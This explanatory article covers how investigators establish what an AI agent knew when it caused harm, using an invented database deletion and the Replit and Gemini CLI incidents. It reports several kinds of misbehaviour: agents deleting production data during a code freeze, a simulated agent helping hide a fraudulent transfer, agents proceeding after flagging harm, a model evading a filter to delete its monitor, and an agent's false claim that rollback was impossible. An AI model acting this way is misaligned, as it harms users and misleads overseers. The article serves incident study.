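# How investigators establish what an AI agent knew when it caused harm

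## What it means to ask what an agent knew

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files and send requests to cloud services. Agents sometimes do damage with these tools. Suppose one has deleted a company's production data, the records its live service runs on. Did the agent know the data was live?

Researchers have started to treat questions like this as a technical field. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post by a group of AI safety researchers, calls the field model forensics and defines its task as establishing why a model acted as it did. Some of the work concerns real damage. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and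 collaboration* (2026), describes what they could learn there about the agents' reasoning.

"Knew" is ambiguous in such an inquiry because a fact can be available to a language model in several ways, and may be available in one way but not another. Looking at how an agent comes to act helps distinguish these ways.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness sends instructions to the model, and the model writes a reply. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a command for outside software, such as a request to delete a database. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the history of the exchange, then the model reads the longer history and writes again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a long task.

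At each step the model can read only its context, which is made up of the instructions, the earlier messages, the tool results and any files it has opened. Any other information has to come from its training. An agent that "looks at" a database is reading text that a tool printed. Many models also write a chain of thought before they act. Some providers show this reasoning in full ("raw") and others show only a summary ("summarised"). The transcript is the stored record of all this.

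A model's messages and its tool calls are separate outputs, and they can contradict each other. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models that only chat with models that act through tools, and reports cases where a model refused in words while making the prohibited tool call. A transcript line such as "I will leave the live database alone" therefore does not establish what the agent did, much less what it knew.

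### Four senses of "it knew"

In an invented case, an engineer asks an agent to free up storage by removing unused test databases. One database on the server, orders-copy, began as a test copy, but the company moved its checkout page onto it in the spring, and it now holds live customer orders. Someone recorded the move in a file of migration notes. The agent deletes orders-copy.

The agent almost certainly had the relevant stored knowledge, meaning what a model can state from training alone. If asked whether deleting a live database is dangerous, it would say yes. But that is little help in establishing whether it recognized the danger when it acted. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports three tests of the same models. The first used direct questions about risky actions, such as whether it is dangerous to run "sudo rm -rf /*", a command that erases the files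 on a Unix machine. The second tested whether the models could identify such risks in concrete situations, and the third tested whether they avoided them when acting. Every agent was nearly perfect on the direct questions, but failures were more common in the second test and most common in the third.

Training could not have taught the agent that orders-copy was live. That fact was in the migration notes. If the agent never opened them, it had the stored knowledge but did not know in the second sense, which is having the information in context. If it did open them, the text was in its context when it issued the command, though perhaps two hundred steps and thirty files back.

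An agent can have information in its context that never shows up in what it writes. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran as an agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was dissolving his startup. The files it read included a $35,000 transfer to Marcus's personal account and a lawyer's instruction not to send investors any figure until she had approved it. When an investor asked why the payout looked low, the agent drafted a reply that left out the transfer. Later, at Marcus's request, it removed the transfer from the spreadsheet. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 wrote that a notice would "materially understate" the payout and refused to send it.

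Lynch and colleagues reasonably take the neighbouring run as a sign that the model could recognise the problem, but this doesn't show whether it did so in the run that went wrong. The order of events also matters. By their account, the agent sent the first notices to all eleven investors before it opened the folder with the incriminating files. It had the facts in context when it wrote the later reply and edited the spreadsheet, but perhaps not when it sent the first emails.

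A belief the model stated during the run is stronger evidence. If the chain of thought at step 40 contains the words "orders-copy now serves checkout", investigators can point to that line, but the agent may still delete the database at step 200. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screens, measured the gap between reading a fact and recognising what it means, and the gap between recognising that and acting on it. The researchers gave agents tasks that ended in a confirmation, some of them harmful because of a recorded fact about a person. They also showed the same models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models answered "stop" in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the record in front of them, and in 2–14% when it had appeared several screens earlier in an email. Agents that reasoned before acting did combine the facts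 and often flagged the harm in their reasoning, but confirmed anyway.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use risky third-party add-ons, has separate grades for "unaware risky execution" and "aware but still executes". Both grades depend entirely on stated belief, so "unaware" means only that the agent gave no explicit sign of recognising the risk. The "aware" grade also includes agents that warn the user after producing the unsafe result. This is too broad for an incident investigation, because a later warning is poor evidence of what the agent believed when it acted.

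Stated beliefs still tend to matter. *AURA-Eval* (2026) grades how far an agent's reasoning about a risk goes, from no awareness, through noticing and assessing it, to projecting how it would unfold. Unsafe actions drop most sharply between noticing a risk and assessing it. Some agents still act unsafely even at the highest grade.

The fourth sense, knowledge in use, is information that affected what the agent did. Investigators can test for it by changing the information and seeing whether the action changes. For example, they could restart the agent many times from a point shortly before the deletion, including the line about checkout in only half the runs. If the agent asks for confirmation more often when the line is there, the line was in use. The line was also in use if the agent more often switches off the alert that would wake the on-call engineer, which is a far worse sign.

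If the agent deletes orders-copy equally often with and without the line, it may have overlooked the line, or it may have registered that the data was live and been indifferent. This null result may not distinguish the two, so investigators cannot rely on knowledge in use alone to decide what the agent knew.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put numbers on the distance between having information and acting on it. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid of walls with a key and a locked door. They estimated what the agent believed about its situation from its internal activity, and what it valued from the moves it chose. The expected shortfall of a move, measured by those values, then splits exactly into two parts:

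Δ = R + I

I is what the agent would gain from knowing its true situation before it chose. R, the belief–action gap, is what it loses by failing to pick the best move given what it already believes. When the model had to move before any reasoning, R made up 0.467 of a total shortfall of 0.681. After reasoning, R was 0.268 of 0.582, so close to half of the remaining shortfall came from information the agent had and did not act on. In three illustrative failures, the model had chosen a blocked direction even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the direction was blocked. These results come from one small model on one nine-by-nine grid, and both I and R rest on estimates, so the proportions may not hold in a case such as a deleted database. The decomposition is still useful because it separates ignorance from failure to use available information, and shows that both can be large.

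### Mistake or misalignment

The word "know" matters most in classifying harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know its outputs would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies the distinction to a single bad action, which is misalignment if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

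For orders-copy, the test is whether the agent knew both that the database was live and that the engineer did not want it deleted. An agent could know the first and be wrong about the second, for example if it took "free up storage" to cover anything with "copy" in its name. The deletion would then still be a mistake, and investigators who established only that the agent knew the data was live would reach the wrong verdict.

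Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly. They count a harm as misalignment if the designers would not endorse its "intrinsic reason", meaning a reason present somewhere in the system or its training. The model need not be able to state the reason; it is enough that researchers could detect it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The definition even covers a stock-trading system whose training led it to "honestly believe" that its fraud was legitimate. It excludes a joke about death that a system tells a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, because the reason for that harm lies outside the system.

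This works well if the agent never opened the migration notes, but less well if it read them and failed to make the connection. In that case the fact was inside the system, which on a literal reading suggests misalignment. But Shah and colleagues also attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities, and failing to connect two facts seems to be such a lack. The forensics post treats the resulting harm as a mistake. Its narrower usage suits incident work better because it separates an agent that missed the note's relevance from one that understood it and acted anyway.

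Mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. The post gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that scans commands for destructive patterns and holds them until a user approves should be enough. A model that intends to get rid of its monitor will get around the filter, for instance by putting the deletion inside a script with a harmless name. Stopping that takes stronger defences that need more resources. Shah and colleagues propose treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and monitoring. Against mistakes, they recommend more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering, such as verifying actions before they take effect and deploying in stages.

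Different mistakes also need different fixes. If the agent never saw the migration notes, the company needs a better label on the database. If the agent saw them but the fact no longer affected its decisions by step 200, a reminder at the moment of deletion would probably help more. In *SEAM*, harmful confirmations fell by 17–27 points when the decisive fact appeared in the record the agent was viewing.

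### One action, many states of knowledge

The log entry for the deletion of orders-copy would be identical in all of these cases:

- The agent never opened the migration notes and took the database for a test copy.
- It opened them early on and failed to connect them with the database it was deleting.
- It recognised that the data was live and thought that the engineer wanted it removed anyway.
- It took the whole task for a simulation with no customers in it.
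- It recognised that the data was live, expected the engineer to object, and deleted it because that was the quickest way to finish.

Only the last is clearly misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* states the general problem as "Behavior underdetermines motivation" and collects ten cases where alarming conduct turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had fed it defamatory material about the company. Anthropic investigated this apparent deception and concluded that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read, and that it had been trained to ignore such attacks. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often alarming conduct has a benign explanation, but they are enough to show that investigators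 can't infer intent from the act alone.

Some researchers look for signs of intent in an agent's pattern of behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of agents that cheat at games, cites two: models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again. The acknowledgement is decent evidence of intent. The repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because it makes chance unlikely but doesn't rule out a stable misunderstanding of the rules. The study's own example of an innocent error is a child who puts a larger disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that forbids it, and a child who has misunderstood the rule will do that every time.

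The model's stated reasons are not enough to establish what it knew, either. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found that in one test setting, the motive a model cited most often was not the one that most affected its behavior. Investigators have no known correct answers to check such findings against, so *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the forensics post, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. The problem is likely to get harder, because a competent misaligned model would tend to act where an innocent explanation is available.

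### Knowing, without a claim about consciousness

None of the four senses requires an agent to be aware of anything. They concern what a model can state, what text it could read, what it wrote and what difference the information made, and people can investigate each of these without a theory of machine minds. The forensics post treats motives similarly, in a way close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. It uses mental terms for simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts, and makes no further claim about what lies behind them.

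Mental terms bring in an assumption from the human case, that someone who knows something at breakfast still knows it at lunch. The post warns, in a passage credited mostly to the researcher Jack Lindsey, that a model may be "split-brained". Models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and a model might hold a belief at one token but not at another. One part of the network might also drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it.

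Measurements by Okcu and colleagues are consistent with this. A probe's accuracy at detecting whether their agent held the key fell from 100% before the agent reasoned to 89.5% just before it acted. Its accuracy at detecting the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The drop does not prove that the model lost the information, which may have moved into a form the probe could not read, but it is reason enough for investigators to ask what an agent knew at a particular step. A belief that the agent wrote down at step 40 is evidence of what it believed then, but investigators need separate evidence that it still held that belief when it deleted orders-copy at step 200.

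## Records to secure before anything else

To work out what an agent knew at a particular step, investigators need records of that step, and many of these last a month or less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public information did not settle whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's requests or identified them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need logs of the email and of Copilot's outputs, its reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences.

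### What developers should report and what they should keep

Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to system factors such as training, to the context of use, and to "cognitive errors", meaning observable flaws in how an agent notices, understands, decides or acts. They sort the information needed to test these explanations into three categories.

- **Activity logs** cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the other parts of the agent, such as filters. An incident report could include a redacted version, or only the parts that aren't sensitive. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the complete logs for investigators, with timestamps, location data, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a label for the component involved.
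- **System documentation and access** covers how developers built and configured the agent. The report would link to published documentation and give the exact model and system version, plus non-sensitive settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Developers would keep details of training, evaluations and safeguards for investigators, along with a log of what changed in each version.
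- **Tool information** starts with which tools the agent had, what they let it do, what data they reached and what credentials they required, all of which belongs in the report. For investigators, developers would keep a record of what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after.

The split protects users' privacy, but a default report would rarely be enough to establish what an agent knew. For orders-copy, the invented database from the previous section, the report would include the names of the model and the database tool. It might well omit the line in the migration notes identifying the database as live, because that is internal company information.

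Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. Because the period starts with the session, logs may still be deleted before the harm surfaces. They also accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under a zero data retention agreement, where the provider stores nothing by default. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce some incidents, such as misuse, but this would do little to prevent a well-meaning customer's agent from deleting the wrong database.

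### The live session

Some evidence can disappear when the agent's program exits or the computer restarts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a copy of the shell environment in which its commands run, which can include settings that determine which server a command reaches. According to Anthropic, the program deletes this copy on a clean exit. Claude Code may also keep drafts and helper scripts in a temporary folder, which Anthropic warns the operating system can clear on a restart. Whoever is at the computer should copy both before closing the session or rebooting. They should also do this before asking the agent what happened, because the questions and answers are added to the session's history.

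A live session matters most when someone has switched off transcript saving, because saving the program's memory may then be the only way to recover what the agent had in context. Claude Code's /heapdump command writes that memory to a file. The file contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held, so Anthropic advises users to delete such files, and investigators who keep one need to handle it carefully.

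### The transcript

The transcript is the main evidence of what information the agent had in context, and the agent's messages in it may contain stated beliefs. Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's own machine and, according to Anthropic, deletes them after 30 days by default. Users can shorten this period to one day or turn transcripts off. In the version that Anthropic described in July 2026, the deletion ran at start-up, so opening the program to look for an old session could delete that session's transcript. A separate file of the prompts the user typed, with their times, has no expiry date and may still show what the user asked for after the transcript is gone.

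GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, also stores sessions locally. GitHub syncs them to the user's account by default, but for business customers only if an administrator has enabled syncing.

The model provider may also hold a copy of the session. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers. For consumers, the period is five years if they allow their data to be used to improve models and 30 days if they don't. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. When the *New York Times* demanded user data in court, OpenAI explained that it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A company should ask its provider on the first day to preserve the session, even if it has found its own copy.

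Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. An agent that runs with its user's permissions could normally edit its own transcript. Investigators should work from a copy and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The hash can't show whether the transcript was edited before it was copied.

### The chain of thought

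Anthropic and OpenAI never give customers the raw chain of thought from their hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers get at most a summary, written by a different model, and Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI provides summaries only to customers who request them, according to its *Reasoning models*. The reasoning a company can read after an incident therefore depends on a setting chosen beforehand.

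Access to models' full reasoning used to be wider. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned it, and in late 2025 Anthropic still told customers who needed it from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. By contrast, anyone can run open models, and OpenAI asks those who host its own to return the raw reasoning by default (*How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*).

An agent may have reasoned even if its reasoning field is empty. Investigators can easily check the token count, because providers bill for reasoning they don't show. In an example response published by OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. Anthropic's interface returns a labelled block when it has withheld part of the reasoning for safety.

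Customers should save even the reasoning blocks that look empty. Each block from a Claude model contains the full reasoning, encrypted, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it when the harness sends it back to continue the conversation. A company that keeps these blocks unaltered can't read them, but Anthropic presumably could, and might still be able to after its own logs have expired. Asking the model to write out its reasoning again is a poor substitute, and on several recent models the request may be refused.

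Investigators can mistake an agent's progress updates for summaries of its reasoning. Some Claude models write these updates between tool calls for the person watching, and they look the same as summarised reasoning when the customer has asked for summaries. A line such as "The copy is unused, removing it now" might summarise how the agent reached its decision, or it might be just what the agent told the user. Either way it is a stated belief, but investigators shouldn't present it as a step in the agent's reasoning without further evidence.

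The context may also include the agent's earlier reasoning. Recent Claude models keep all of it by default, while older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, keep it only until the user sends another message. Suppose an agent running on one of these older models wrote in its reasoning at step 40 that orders-copy served the checkout page. It could still read that sentence at step 200 if it had worked without interruption, but not if the engineer had typed "carry on" at step 120. The saved transcript may still contain the sentence even if the agent could no longer read it.

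### Instructions and files

The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives at the start of every session. The developer of the harness usually writes it, and it may be missing from the user's transcript. Anthropic says a Claude Code transcript contains messages, tool calls and tool results, but doesn't mention the system prompt. Rule files add instructions from the user or the company, such as "never change a database that serves customers". The system prompt and rule files are evidence of what information the agent had in context. They also help show whether it knew what the user wanted, which is half of the test for misalignment.

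Engineers often edit the rule files on the company's machines within hours of an accident, adding a rule to stop it from recurring. Version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, will usually have the earlier text of shared rules, but not of private rule files that users keep out of it. Claude Code keeps a local copy of settings that an organisation manages centrally and updates it at every launch, so restarting the program can overwrite the settings that applied during the accident. Investigators also need the command that started the session, because options given there can override the settings files.

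A snapshot of the file system shows what the agent could have read. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists file-system snapshots and the message transcript as the minimum a company must keep for anyone to replicate an incident. Claude Code's own copies are not enough, because it saves only the earlier state of files the agent edited and deletes those copies on the same 30-day schedule as transcripts. They would not include migration notes that the agent opened but never changed. If a colleague corrected those notes after the incident, only a snapshot or backup could show the version the agent opened.

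A snapshot is most useful alongside the transcript, because on its own it can't establish that the agent read anything. If the transcript shows that the agent opened only the first hundred lines of the notes, and the snapshot shows the warning at line 140, the agent could not have learned of the warning from that file.

### Cloud and database logs

The company's cloud provider and its database keep their own logs of the requests they receive. How long these last depends on the service and the customer's settings, and some events are recorded only if the customer had already turned logging on. Someone should check both on the first day and export whatever logs exist. If the logs sit in the same account as the deleted data, the export should be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach it.

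Logs from the affected systems are better evidence of what happened than the transcript. A transcript records that the model issued a command and that some text came back. The command may have failed silently, or the connection may have dropped after the database carried out a deletion. The agent may have written a script that ran an hour later. The returned text may even be false. The database's log comes from the system that did the deleting, and an agent without administrator rights normally can't edit it.

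The log may not show who acted, though. It typically records an account, and if the agent used the engineer's login, its actions look the same as the engineer's. This is one reason Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent obtained its access.

For what the agent had read, the order reverses, and the transcript takes priority over outside logs. Those logs can show that a program opened the migration notes, but a search command opens every file in a folder and prints only the lines that match. If nothing in the notes matched, the computer would log them as read even though the model received none of their text. Only the transcript shows what text came back. If a tool reported that orders-copy had no connections when it had hundreds, the database log would show the error, but a verdict on the agent's knowledge would still have to start from the report in the transcript.

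### Model version and settings

Investigators have to question the model that the agent ran on to test its stored knowledge, and run it again to test its knowledge in use. The provider knows which exact version the agent used, and the customer's logs may also record it, but this information is useful only while the provider still offers that version.

Investigators should record which model version ran each step. A harness may switch models partway through a session, for example when a safety filter stops the first one, and Anthropic explains that the new model often can't read the old one's reasoning. So the model that deleted orders-copy may not be the one that worked out what orders-copy was for.

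Investigators also need the model's settings, although which ones matter has changed. Ezell and colleagues ask for temperature and random seed. Recent Claude models accept only the default temperature, so the settings to record are whether reasoning was on and the effort level, which governs how much work the model puts into a response. Both become part of the prompt, so changing either one changes the model's input. A seed is supposed to make random choices repeatable, but Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models, promises only a best effort and tells customers to watch a fingerprint that tracks changes in its systems. So even with complete records, rerunning the agent may not reproduce what it did.

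### Gaps in a transcript that looks complete

The most misleading gap comes from compression. A model can read only so much text at once, so in long sessions a harness or provider replaces the older history with something shorter. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version that produces an encrypted item people aren't meant to be able to interpret. According to *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's instructions, the user's messages survive word for word, while the encrypted item replaces the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. This can happen without anyone asking for it, since OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, calls the function automatically when it runs through the gateway of Vercel, a cloud company.

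In the compressed history, the gap appears as a run of user messages with no replies between them, next to an item of unreadable text. If the harness also saved the full history, that version may show no gap, and investigators risk assuming that the agent could still read text it had lost. Suppose the agent opened the migration notes at step 30, its history was compressed at step 150, and it deleted the database at step 200. By then it had only whatever the encrypted item preserved of the notes. The full history is the right record for what the agent had read by step 150, and the compressed history is the right record for what it could read when it deleted the database.

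Investigators can make a different error with sub-agents, which are additional agents that the main one starts for part of a task, each with its own context. Claude Code stores their transcripts in a separate folder, so someone who copies only the main file will see the task the main agent sent and the answer it received, but not the sub-agent's work in between. A sub-agent might have read that orders-copy was live and reported only that the notes contained "no blockers". The main agent would then have deleted the database without that fact ever being in its context. Investigators who report that "the agent knew" therefore have to specify which agent.

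Claude Code also moves large tool outputs into separate files. Investigators should copy these files and check how much of each one the model received.

A transcript is hard to line up with outside logs when some entries have no timestamps or when an export preserves only the order of events. Investigators can tell from the order that the agent read the notes before it issued the deletion, but not whether a colleague had already added the warning by the time the agent read them. They can often recover approximate times by finding events that appear in both records, such as a distinctive database query, and placing the other steps between them. Even when both records have times, the clocks may disagree or use different time zones, which investigators can detect by comparing the times recorded for the same events.

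The table shows what each record can contribute to the four senses of knowing. A dash means that it contributes little or nothing directly.

| Record | Stored knowledge | Information in context | Stated belief | Knowledge in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live session state | — | Conversation not saved to disk | Drafts and plans in temporary files | Shell environment for a re-run |
| Transcript | — | Main evidence of what the model received | The agent's messages | Starting point for a re-run |
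| Chain of thought | — | Earlier reasoning, if the model could still read it | Strongest if raw, weaker if summarised | Suggests which facts to change |
| System prompt and rule files | — | Standing instructions | — | Needed to rebuild the context |
| File-system snapshot | — | What the agent could have opened | — | Lets tools return the same files |
| Cloud and database logs | — | — | — | Confirm which action a re-run must reproduce |
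| Model version and settings | Identify the model to question | — | — | Identify the model to re-run |

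## What an agent's own explanation is worth

Investigators can question the agent once the records are safe, though most users do so much sooner. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, found that a coding agent from the software platform Replit had deleted his production database, and he demanded an explanation. The agent wrote that it had panicked. This was a self-explanation, an agent's account of its own action, given after the event. It mixed statements that anyone with the records could check, at least one false claim, and a motive that no record could confirm, all in the same tone of remorse.

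### The Replit deletion

Lemkin had spent about nine days building an app by telling the agent what he wanted. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without asking. In a post reproduced in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. SaaStr explains that this was possible because the app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

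It is unclear whether the widely repeated figure of eleven warnings in capital letters refers to the freeze. According to SaaStr, the agent broke the freeze despite these warnings. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's remark about them directly after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. If he meant the fictional people, the warnings are not evidence of what the agent knew about the freeze. Investigators would have to find all eleven in the transcript and check what each one prohibited.

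Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes. The agent first reported that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last login. It then wrote that it had run a command, npm run db:push, "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It said it had thought the command was safe because a tool called Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". It also admitted violating an instruction in the project's replit.md file, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In a later message it wrote, "I destroyed all production data."

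These statements don't fit together. Drizzle compares a database's structure with the structure defined in the code, and db:push changes the database to match. If Drizzle found no differences, the command should have changed nothing. And if the database was already empty when the agent ran the command, something else had emptied it. An earlier command from the agent might have done so. Or the query that came back empty might have been faulty, and db:push might have caused the loss after all. Masad confirmed in his post that the agent deleted the data but didn't name the command. The agent's emphatic confession can't settle which of these happened, but the database's log could.

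The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work". According to The Register, Lemkin had first used Replit that month, so the app could not have taken months to build, although he may have been collecting the contacts for longer.

The agent's most consequential error was telling Lemkin that Replit could not roll the database back and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin then posted that "the rollback did work". (LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* dates the post 18 July and The Register dates it 19 July, probably because of time zones.) SaaStr writes that the false information nearly prevented the recovery.

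Lemkin called this lying. To lie, the agent would have had to know that a rollback was possible, and the public evidence suggests that it didn't. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered "any database changes", but a public web page is not in an agent's context unless something puts it there. Replit's changelog for 1 August 2025 announces that the agent can now read the company's documentation. Missing documentation explains why the agent didn't know about the feature, but not why it wrote that it had destroyed all versions rather than that it wasn't sure. The agent seems to have invented that detail, though only the full transcript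 could show whether it had come across the rollback feature during those nine days.

The distinction between mistake and misalignment applies separately to each act. Running any command during the freeze may have been a knowing violation, if the instruction in replit.md was in the agent's context at the time. Destroying the data was a mistake if the agent thought the command was harmless. The agent's explanation supports both readings, but neither is established until someone checks the explanation against the run.

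### The Gemini CLI file loss

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost his files the same month to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to a WinBuzzer report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The mkdir command to create the folder failed, but the agent didn't detect the failure and went on to move the files into a folder that did not exist.

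Hacker News commenters discussing anuraag2601's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, quoted the agent's closing message. The agent wrote that mkdir "likely failed silently", that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful, and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It also admitted to "gross incompetence".

The claim about the location is probably wrong. According to the summary in AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. A command that moves a file to a missing folder can instead rename the file to the folder's name. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first. A user who believed the agent would search the disk for files that no longer existed. The agent wrote in the same message that its security constraints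 kept it from searching outside the project folder, so it had no observation to support its claim.

The account of the overwriting is itself a reconstruction, and the database describes the overwriting as alleged. Investigators can check the account by running the recorded commands on dummy files. They should use the same shell the agent used, because Windows shells differ in how they handle a missing destination.

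Investigators can use the transcript to settle the statement about mkdir. The database's editors point to a GitHub issue with a purported record of the whole session. If mkdir returned an error message, the failure was not silent, and the agent had the error in context when it began moving files. If mkdir returned nothing, the agent had no direct sign of failure, although it could have listed the folder to check. The first case suggests that the agent misread its results and the second that the harness should have reported the failure, but the phrase "gross incompetence" fits both equally well.

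### How a self-explanation arises

When a user types "Why did you delete it?", the model generates its reply the same way it generated its earlier messages, from the conversation history with the new question added at the end. It can draw on that text, its training, and whatever internal activity arises as it processes the text, but not on a separate memory of the event.

The text an agent uses to explain itself may be missing the reasoning behind its actions. A harness may have compressed the history since the deletion, and with older Claude models, the earlier reasoning is removed when the user asks for an explanation. The model then has only a list of commands and results, and it fills in plausible reasons for them.

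The model explaining an action may not be the model that took it. If the harness has switched models, or the user reopens the session a month later when a newer version is the default, the new model will read the transcript and describe the earlier model's decisions in the first person, and its reply may not reveal the change.

The way a question is asked also affects an agent's answer. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done, and it gave itself 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. In the post *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke, an engineer who read Lemkin's thread, notes that Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team, and advises against forcing a model to admit fault. A transcript full of accusations makes a contrite reply more likely whatever the facts, because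 such exchanges usually continue with an apology and because developers train models to satisfy the user.

An agent's confession is less persuasive than a person's. People rarely admit to serious wrongdoing they didn't commit, because they have a lot to lose. An agent typically loses nothing by confessing, and agreeing may be the easiest reply. The "confession" written by the agent that deleted PocketOS's data in 2026 therefore deserves caution.

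### Reading the transcript and recalling the decision

Some statements in a self-explanation, such as which command ran, require no memory, because a model that can read the transcript can report them much as an outsider could. Others are about what happened inside the model when it chose the command, and the transcript may contain nothing about that. The Replit agent's account includes both kinds.

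| The agent's statement | Could it read this in the transcript? | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| It ran npm run db:push | Yes, as a tool call | The database's log |
| replit.md prohibited changes | Yes, if the file was in its context | The saved file, and the step at which the agent received it |
| Drizzle reported "No changes detected" | Yes, as a tool result | Whether the message came before the command |
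| It thought the command was safe | Only if it wrote so at the time | Its reasoning from the run, and re-runs without the Drizzle message |
| It panicked | Only if it wrote so at the time | Re-runs with and without the empty query result |
| A rollback was impossible | Only if a tool or document reported it | Trying a rollback |

The agent's statement about safety matters most for the verdict, but it is hard to check. The agent may have formed that belief before acting, or it may have found the Drizzle message afterwards while looking for a reason. It could have written the same sentence in either case. If the message came after the command in the transcript, investigators could at least rule out the first possibility.

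"Panicked" is even harder to interpret. At most, it could mean that an empty query result made the agent act faster and check less, which investigators can test by re-running the agent. It doesn't help the inquiry as a report of a feeling.

### Evidence against trusting the account

Researchers at Anthropic found that a model gave a false account of how it did a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, while a parallel one used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it had to end in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

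The model described a correct way to add, but it had not added that way. The transcript contained only a question and an answer, with no record of the method, so the model gave the explanation that people usually give. An agent that has broken something can likewise say that it panicked, because people who act rashly in an emergency often say this, and the text that models learn from contains many examples.

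A model does a sum in a fraction of a second, without writing out any reasoning. An agent that works for hours writes down much of what it is doing, so it has more to draw on when it later explains its actions. How far that written reasoning can be trusted is a separate question. The arithmetic result applies most directly to moments when the agent chose one command over another and wrote nothing about why.

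*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, gives three general reasons to doubt them. It argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, that asking for an explanation can change the decision the model is supposed to explain, and that models may produce coherent but misleading reasons through flattery, invention or bias.

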